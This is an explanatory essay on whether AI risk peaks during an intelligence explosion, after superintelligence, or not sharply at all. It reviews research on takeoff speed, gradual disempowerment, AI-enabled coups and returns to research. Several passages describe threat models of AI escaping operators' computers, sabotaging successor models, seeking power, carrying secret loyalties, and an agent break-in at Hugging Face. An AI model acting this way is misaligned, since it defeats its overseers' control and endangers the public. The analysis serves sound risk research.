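The AI Futures Project places the danger at a somewhat lower level of capability than Cotton-Barratt does. Its regulatory proposals cover the takeoff period, which ends about where mild superintelligence begins, and it worries most about how fast AI progresses late in the explosion. It also discusses the risk of an AI takeover, whereas Cotton-Barratt discusses what it would take to prevent one.

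The group gives two reasons for wanting a late slowdown: going too fast is riskier at that stage, and extra time is more useful because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Only the first reason is about when the danger is greatest, since the second would favor a late slowdown even if the danger were constant.

These judgements shape the group's choice of policy. It calculates that if companies had to spend fixed shares of their computing power on customers and safety research from the start of the takeoff period, most of the time gained would come at relatively low levels of capability, which it calls the opposite of what it wants. A rule that only older models may do AI research would slow progress more at the higher levels. It would also have its largest effect if takeoff were fast, which the group considers the more dangerous case.

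The group allows for exceptions. If rivals can easily steal or copy models, it may be better to spend extra time at lower levels, where there is less to steal. Its discussion of when a slowdown should begin also leaves open which levels carry most of the risk, and the group publishes no estimate of risk by level.

Its members are firmer about the overall pace. In Axios' *First look* (2026), one of them, Thomas Larsen, says he wants superintelligence to take perhaps a decade to develop, "as opposed to just a single year".

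### Three routes to harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous. These dangers depend on different things, so they need not peak at the same level of capability.

During an intelligence explosion, AI capability could grow faster than society can steer it or adapt to it. An explosion would bring forward biological and cyber attacks, disruption of the labour market and loss of control, leaving less time to prepare for each. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. This danger depends on how fast AI advances relative to how fast institutions respond, so even fairly modest systems could do great harm if they arrived suddenly.

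Another route is the loss of oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and lose the expertise to recognise them. Recent models are already harder to oversee, and nobody has a reliable way to use AI to oversee them. More capable systems might also keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain. This route fits Cotton-Barratt's argument best, because the problem gets worse as systems surpass the people supervising them.

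The remaining route is that the checks on power between states, companies and branches of government erode. These checks work only while nobody can plan and act far more effectively than everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military technology into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might strike first. A group with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. Later, once AI ran important parts of the state, anyone seizing power would need fewer people to cooperate.

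This danger depends on how far the leader's AI capabilities are ahead of everyone else's. Acceleration widens that gap even if rivals stay the same number of months behind. On the timetable above, a rival three months behind trails by about a tenth of the takeoff range at month 11 and by half the range at month 18.

Chan and colleagues stress that all of this is uncertain. Uneven progress across fields could give society more warning. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. AI could also accelerate safety research, rivals could catch up quickly enough to preserve checks on power, and better AI could make the world more stable in areas where defence has the advantage. They argue that an explosion would make advanced AI riskier than slower progress would. This leaves open whether the danger would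 be even greater afterwards.

### What would move the peak

The timetable from Gan's scenario can show how much the argument depends on safety research falling behind. This example assumes that, without safety work, the step hazard would double with each quarter of the takeoff range (an invented figure), and that safety research cuts all later hazards by about 8 percent a month, as in the earlier illustration. The table gives the step hazard at the end of each quarter, with the first set to 1.

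| Quarter of the takeoff range | Months it takes | Safety research at a steady pace | Safety research speeds up equally | Steady pace, with an 8-month pause before the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Third | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Last | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

With safety research at a steady pace, the last quarter is more than four times as dangerous as the first. If safety research speeds up as much as capability research, every quarter includes as much safety work as the first, and the hazard falls from the start. The last quarter would then be the most dangerous only if the underlying danger grew more than 2.6-fold from one quarter to the next, in which case it would be the most dangerous at any speed. Even with equal acceleration, the monthly danger is about five times as high at the end, because the final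 month contains a hazard of about 0.5, while the first quarter spreads a hazard of 1 over eleven months.

A pause moves the peak less. An eight-month pause before the last quarter makes the third quarter the most dangerous, but a pause shorter than about seven months leaves the peak where it was. The effect depends on how companies use their computing power during the pause. Gan considers one case in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety, and another in which all computing power serves customers. The second kind of pause adds no safety knowledge in the model, so the last quarter would be as dangerous as before, and people would have lived with the state hazard of existing systems for eight more months.

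Pausing can also make the next stage faster. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power may accumulate during an international slowdown and cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapses. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that returned to its old allocation after a year's pause would do capability research twice as fast.

### Whether an explosion would be too short to be dangerous

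One possible advantage of speed is that dangerous stages pass quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the latest version of their paper that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. On the timetable above, AI spends eleven times as long in the first quarter of the takeoff range as in the last, so the monthly state hazard would have to be eleven times as high in the last quarter to do as much harm. If the danger came mainly from having AI systems in use, most of it could build up early, while progress was still slow.

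The reply is that speed does not reduce step hazard, because developers still train every unfamiliar system along the way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this for risky experiments in general. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that bringing experiments forward leaves their cumulative risk unchanged unless the hazard is "strictly convex" in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the rate more than doubles the monthly hazard. If doubling the rate quadrupled the monthly hazard, for instance, crossing the range in half the time would double the total risk from the steps.

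AI research could plausibly behave like this, because faster progress gives the same reviewers more incidents to handle at once. Nobody has measured how strong the effect is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that, in their model, some growth is safer than none as long as there is any state risk, so even a steep rise in step hazard is an argument for slower growth rather than permanent stagnation.

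Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other argument for speed is harder to apply to an explosion. They expect richer societies to sacrifice more for safety, so faster growth can bring a low-risk period sooner. But governments and companies need time to turn new wealth into safety measures, and they would have a month in the final quarter of Gan's takeoff period. A short explosion also limits state hazard only if the systems at the end are safer than those in the middle. Otherwise, people would keep living with the most dangerous systems after the explosion ends.

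## The view that the greatest danger comes after superintelligence

Some researchers think most of the danger would still lie ahead even if an intelligence explosion ended with AI systems that do what their developers want. They worry that people will lose influence over institutions that no longer need them, that AI-driven science will produce weapons faster than defences, and that a small group will use obedient AI to take power permanently.

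The claim is usually about total risk, not the hazard in any particular month. A hazard of only 0.001 a year would add up to 0.2 over 200 years, so someone can expect most of the risk to come later and still agree that the most dangerous months are during the takeoff period.

### A century of decisions in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This would raise "grand challenges", decisions that noticeably change how well the whole future goes. These include AI takeover, new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

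They illustrate the problem by imagining the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If people also thought and negotiated ten times faster, only the dates would change, but people and their institutions are hard to speed up. It would be as if technology had advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

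A series of challenges can be dangerous even if no single one is especially dangerous. For example, eight independent challenges, each with a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, carry a combined risk of about 22 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a society that handles one challenge well to be better at handling the rest, so the combined risk would probably be lower than 22 percent even if each challenge still carried a 3 percent risk.

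### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible but more important reason is that none of these systems can run without human work and thought.

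In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies pay people because they need their work, then produce what those people want to buy. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff and close human oversight would lose to competitors that didn't. Wages would disappear, and companies would produce for whoever still had money. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

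Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less accountable, and if AI ran its police and army too, nobody in them could refuse an order. Such refusals have mattered, as when a Soviet officer named Arkhipov talked his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI-controlled weapons would allow such disobedience, and warns that commanders will want to replace human operators with faster and cheaper systems.

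Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas without human help, an ideology could flourish even if its human followers fared badly.

Fixing one of these systems can put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who have lost their wages. This replaces their income, but it makes them dependent on the state just as the state stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, since each could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

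The drift could begin well before superintelligence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, whose work may already reflect human values less well. People would have some leverage at that stage because AI would still need them.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to work out when that leverage runs out. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, people need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce with no human help. If the AI cares nothing for people, and sustaining the human workforce takes no more than that same share, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without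 each other only if

θ < 1 − 1/*s*.

With *s* = 10, no such deal exists once AI could produce 90 percent of its output alone. After that, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them or they can still impose large costs on it. If there is no limit to the resources it wants, the care required approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable.

The condition does not include the AI's level of intelligence. A system might surpass every human expert and still depend on people to build its chips and run its power stations. This mechanism could therefore become most dangerous well after mild superintelligence, when robots can maintain the whole supply chain. Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, but accepts that it might not if new tasks for people keep appearing.

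### New weapons and slow defences

Misuse of early human-level AI systems mostly involves weapons somebody already knows how to make. After an intelligence explosion, the concern shifts to weapons nobody has yet invented and to factories that can build existing kinds in vast numbers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Building such a swarm currently costs much less than defending against it. Another possible danger is "mirror" bacteria, which would be made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life and which the immune system could do little to fight. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a war with today's nuclear arsenals would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter,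 but they think one would be much more likely if a vastly larger industrial base produced correspondingly larger arsenals.

Defences would still take longer to deploy than to design. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposed defences against engineered pathogens include germ-killing lamps in indoor spaces, stockpiles of protective equipment and a network to detect outbreaks. Even a successful defence can be destabilising. A nuclear power with a reliable missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so a rival might strike before the shield was finished.

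MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the annual risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years, but give no figure for the increase. The state hazard from living with the new weapons could last long after research slows, unless defences catch up.

### Power that a small group could keep

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs willing soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that others will use, including military robots, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

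Coups of this kind don't require general superintelligence. Forethought has in mind AI that surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger of such coups probably arrives before the danger of an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to take over with the help of willing people who already hold some power.

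Superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators die and their supporters change sides, but a regime with a perfectly loyal AI model could save a copy and use it to keep replacing its workforce. Such a catastrophe might become unavoidable during the takeoff period but do most of its harm later.

A country or company could also pull away from the rest without a coup, because accelerating growth widens a lead in economic output just as it widens a lead in AI. In a toy model from MacAskill and Moorhouse, output grows as e^(t²). A leader one unit of time ahead has e^(2t+1) times its rival's output, or 20 times at t = 1 and nearly 150 times at t = 2.

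*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power isn't in itself a catastrophe. A convincing scenario has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Loyal automated armies would largely explain why nobody could, but whether the rulers would do terrible things depends on who they are.

*PowerBench* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to people trying to shift power, cites an Anthropic policy against helping to concentrate power illegitimately. Such a rule might stop an ordinary customer, but it offers much less protection against the people who decide how to train the model.

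### A safety tax that never ends

Even after the safety tax peaks, aligned systems may always need some monitoring, or perform slightly worse than systems built without regard for safety. Any such lasting disadvantage gives someone a reason to abandon safety measures.

Competition may then let reckless countries and companies outgrow careful ones, or push careful ones to lower their standards to keep up. AI systems could face similar selection. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), systems that don't prioritise gaining power will probably lose influence to those that do, which could end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. Mohseni finds that when AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises the misaligned ones, for instance by retiring them, and that enforcement is a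 permanent burden.

How much safety measures slow growth matters a great deal. Suppose careless operators start with 1 percent of all resources, everyone reinvests what they earn, and safety measures lower careful operators' growth rate by a twentieth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar power on Earth could raise energy use a hundredfold, and solar farms in space a further billionfold. If the careless operators' resources grew by the combined factor of 10¹¹, their share would rise only to about 3.5 percent. If safety measures lowered the careful operators' growth rate by a fifth instead, the careless operators' share would rise to about 62 percent.

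These results depend on the total amount of growth, and its speed determines only when they occur. At 3 percent a year, growing by a factor of 10¹¹ takes more than 850 years. An economy that doubled every year would take 37 years. An intelligence explosion could therefore bring a problem of the distant future into the lifetimes of people now alive.

A small safety tax might survive this kind of competition. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes keeping the tax small by reserving costly safety measures for the riskiest tasks. If a specially safe system costs ten times as much but handles only 1 percent of the work, average costs rise by 9 percent. This approach would help against weapons or sabotage, where a careful developer can hope to identify the dangerous tasks. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, which comes from the combined effect of billions of ordinary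 tasks. And careless operators might need only a tiny share of the economy's resources to build a terrible weapon.

### Whether aligned superintelligence would solve the rest

Many people who expect superintelligence think the outcome depends entirely on whether the first superintelligent systems are aligned. In their view, misaligned systems will take over and the later challenges will never arise, while aligned systems can solve those challenges far better than people could. Models that count risk only until the end of the takeoff period rest on a similar assumption.

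MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences to arrive late, and see limited value in preparing for them now. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, makes a broader case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He grants that wages may vanish, but points out that people will still own the capital, so the income will go to them, or at least to a small fraction of them. AI can invest for them, and governments can tax any income AI systems earn. Consumers with money can also reject a culture that harms them.

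Davidson also doubts that the people in charge would lose power. A few governments and companies control the leading systems, and if alignment works, their leaders can ask truthful superintelligent advisers where events are heading. It's hard to see why they would compete until they had all lost control. Slight misalignment may not last, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment during the years that disempowerment takes. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He describes the piece as very rough notes from a couple of days' work.

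Jan Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants and approves of could still contribute to gradual disempowerment. Property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them, and people may not control income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over the money. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the government as an institution, while the officials nominally in charge approve its decisions.

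Another commenter pointed out that the comparison with kings also works against Kulveit, because English monarchs lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like an AI takeover than a slow drift. Davidson asked why officials would not notice what was happening and change the AI's goals. His best answer was that people might prefer AI that flatters them, so companies might stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on the scale required.

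In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that restrains it, such as political movements against AI. Societies rarely move towards disaster without resisting, which makes a smooth loss of influence less likely. But Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come before superintelligence exists, from people's reaction to the prospect of it.

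Zvi is much more pessimistic than Davidson. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users, and thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive it for long. They disagree partly about whether leaders would coordinate, which no experiment on today's systems can settle.

Writers agree more about who would benefit from obedient AI. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or leave power with a small elite. A superintelligence loyal to that elite could solve many problems without restoring anyone else's influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if a group had already used weaker AI to seize power, it would also control the later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask the superintelligence to undo the seizure.

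Other opportunities also pass before advanced AI can help with them. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the people in office when superintelligence appears will decide how to use it. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, and could commit now to sharing. Once one country has superintelligence, that country no longer has this reason to agree.

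## The view that risk has no sharp peak

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, tie the danger to what people do with AI systems, whereas the views described so far mostly tie it to what the systems can do. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they expect the effects to reach different industries at different times, so danger could be rising in one while it falls in another. In a later essay, listed in their *At a glance*, they write that there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

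### Why adoption limits speed

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people tend to group together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. They think that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its use, and therefore that the speed of invention matters much less than it seems.

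Proponents of this view use electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that this kind of reorganisation has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

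Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold to hospitals by the software company Epic, did well in testing but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made. The game-playing system AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe.

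If this is right, automating AI research speeds up only the first part of a long process. Suppose, for illustration, that a new capability takes one year of research, two years to turn into products and ten years to spread through an industry. Making the research ten times as fast would cut the total from 13 years to 12.1.

AI might also speed up the later stages, for instance by writing the products, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to help less than people hope. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, which societies probably won't let AI developers expand quickly. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, and a better model can't shorten the wait to see whether patients recover.

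### Many small peaks

On this view, nearly all the danger is state hazard, which depends on how widely people use AI and how good their defences are. Suppose AI creates ten dangerous uses, each with a hazard of 0.004 a year for the five years it takes rules and defences to catch up. If all ten begin together, the total hazard is 0.04 a year for five years. If they begin two years apart, the total never exceeds 0.012 a year but the danger lasts for 23 years. The cumulative hazard is 0.2 in both cases, so a flat curve can contain as much risk as a steep one. But the flat curve lets people learn from the first failures before the later uses begin.

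History partly supports the idea that danger falls once rules catch up. American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies all competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Social media turned out worse, as its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so the danger won't always fall by itself. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission for anyone worried about catastrophe.

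In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are most concerned about inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the decline of the free press, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human survival. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, before better measurements ruled out an impact. They also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk in general, because there are no similar past events and no precise model to base them on. That objection applies to any estimated risk curve, whether peaked or flat.

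### Attackers don't have to wait

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson compared AI with older technologies in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly, but argued that its risks were abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers did not foresee.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), concedes that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. The danger of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. This affects the shape of the curve, because a single model that is good at hacking can endanger schools, hospitals and power grids in the same month. The ten uses in the example above would then begin together.

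Kapoor and Narayanan expect such spikes in risk to be survivable. When the first internet worms appeared, attackers had a large advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match have been free for years, and they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

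They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay wider access by a few months at most. If a society relied only on those restrictions, one leak or one cheaper training method could leave it with no defences.

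Advocates of resilience acknowledge two weaknesses in their approach. It requires many agencies and industries to work together, which the US government does badly, so the defences that would prevent a sharp peak in risk may not exist when people need them. Some of the measures these advocates favour, such as releasing models openly, would also make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

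### How researchers divide

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some evidence on how many AI researchers share this outlook. It is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and drew on 14 questions about how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and the risks and remedies.

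Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data, so at least 11 must have done both. Their worry doesn't seem to depend on a full intelligence explosion. In 18 interviews, people described automated research as amplifying every other AI risk, and in 17 they feared that society would adapt too slowly. The first concern is compatible with many small peaks, but the second directly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which relies on society adapting.

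Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles, particularly in generating and recognising good ideas. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one by one. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to sound optimistic to investors. Some company researchers also expected gradual change, and one complained of an "all or nothing view" of self-improvement.

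The study can't show which stage researchers consider most dangerous, because the interviewers didn't ask about it. The sample is also not representative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and partly from workshops on topics such as self-improving AI. The interviews also predate the AI systems of 2026.

### Why new evidence may not settle it

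People from both camps, including Kapoor and the AI Futures Project's Thomas Larsen, attended a July 2025 workshop. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on it in *When AI Builds AI*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University.

The participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Some imagined an intelligence explosion, though the feedback loop behind it could die out if each round of research produced too little improvement to sustain the next. Others expected that a few tasks AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes, would hold back everything else. Others thought new tasks for people would keep appearing as AI took over the old ones, so progress might be fast but people would remain central. Only the explosion clearly implies a sharp peak in risk during takeoff.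 If people stay central to the research, they keep many of their chances to notice that something is wrong.

Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle which view is right, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see a sign of limited intelligence, while people expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates a larger share of research, those expecting fast progress see the start of an explosion in AI capabilities, while sceptics see AI finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

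The disagreement over whether skill at AI research carries over to other work may be easier to test. If systems that automate AI research can learn an unfamiliar job from little data, and can replace slow trial and error with simulation, their effects could spread rapidly beyond the AI companies. If they need large amounts of data from each new field, their effects will take longer to spread, which will give governments time to respond. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI learns from less data as automation proceeds. The participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparation should start now.

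### Systems that never leave the company

The hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a system that an AI company uses for its own research before anyone else has it. The company needs no customers, and its staff already know how to use the system. In Field and colleagues' interviews, half of the 20 people with a clear view expected companies to keep such systems to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating in the outside world. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will improve itself so much that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter.

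In his July 2026 answer, Narayanan concedes that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, causes a break with the past. But he thinks the term covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a model tries many small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, as automated tools have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. He expects early self-improvement to help most in areas where results are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency.

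He also argues that self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate developments, none of which guarantees another. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. He is less sure that AI will continue to lag in creativity, and calls his explanations for that lag hypotheses.

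This argument addresses jobs better than loss of control, because an agent doesn't have to transform the economy to sabotage its successor. To prevent loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power of AI systems, however capable they become. They would give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect organisations to demand good behaviour in minor roles before trusting AI with major ones. They also oppose companies building "AI organizations" that operate in parallel with ordinary ones. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and others, 2025), written with forecasters from the AI Futures Project, they support independent audits and preventing unmonitored self-improvement.

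Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore depends on AI companies tightly controlling their agents, but the companies are giving agents wide permissions and reviewing very little of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Market pressure works for errors customers can see, but hidden sabotage of a future model would cost the company nothing until much later.

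OpenAI discovered the break-in at Hugging Face ten days after Narayanan gave the lecture. The limited damage partly fits his view. But the agents ran mostly on an unreleased model, so slow public adoption did not delay the attack. Either internal testing counts as a use of AI that avoids the usual limits on how quickly people adopt it, or it is part of development, and development can be dangerous on its own.

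Slow adoption could still help after such a failure. A corrupted model would take years to spread into banks, power grids and armies, and people could use that time to find the flaw and withdraw the model. But they would need access to the model, and a company that keeps its best systems private decides who gets access.

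## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Whether AI risk has a sharp peak depends first on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speedup is modest, dangerous abilities will probably arrive years apart, but they could arrive within months of one another if each improvement brings the next one sooner.

### The returns to research effort

Much of this debate is about the returns to research effort, written *r*. If a developer doubles its research effort and its software becomes twice as good, *r* is 1, and if the software becomes four times as good, *r* is 2. "Twice as good" usually means that the developer needs half as much computing power for a model of a given ability.

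Once AI does all the research, more efficient software enlarges the research workforce, because the same computers can run more AI researchers. Progress then depends on whether this workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, which r measures. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Any acceleration will eventually end, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

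In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r by comparing past gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1.

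Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the tenfold pace mentioned earlier. Write A for the quality of the software and E for research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ reflects how much extra effort helps, and r = λ/β. Under full automation E grows in proportion to A, so the pace of progress is proportional to A^(λ−β). Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of quality then makes progress 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress would then take five weeks.

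The same formula gives an infinite pace after about 19 months, so it must fail by then, and the tenfold figure comes from uncomfortably close to that time. Economists have tested such models mainly on inputs that grow a few percent a year. The calculation also assumes that only research labour is scarce, and that making software twice as good has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers.

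The data also have problems. Paper counts miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that came to language models from computer vision. The estimates also cover years when computing power grew very quickly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and one brilliant AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

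Ho and Whitfill also tried replacing paper counts with OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

### What could hold an explosion back

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while computing power stays fixed, each can run fewer experiments. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. In a standard economic formula, labour then contributes only a third of research effort, so they divide every estimate of r by three, which brings them all below 1. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling would take about 46 percent longer than the one before.

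Progress could still speed up sharply at first, even if it eventually fades. In the same formula, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort tenfold even if computing power stays fixed. But the increase would have to come suddenly, and companies are handing research over to AI gradually. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a formula in which labour is a poorer substitute for computing power. With one commonly discussed setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, which is still a very high limit.

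In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how well labour can replace computing power, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and better prediction methods might make most large experiments unnecessary.

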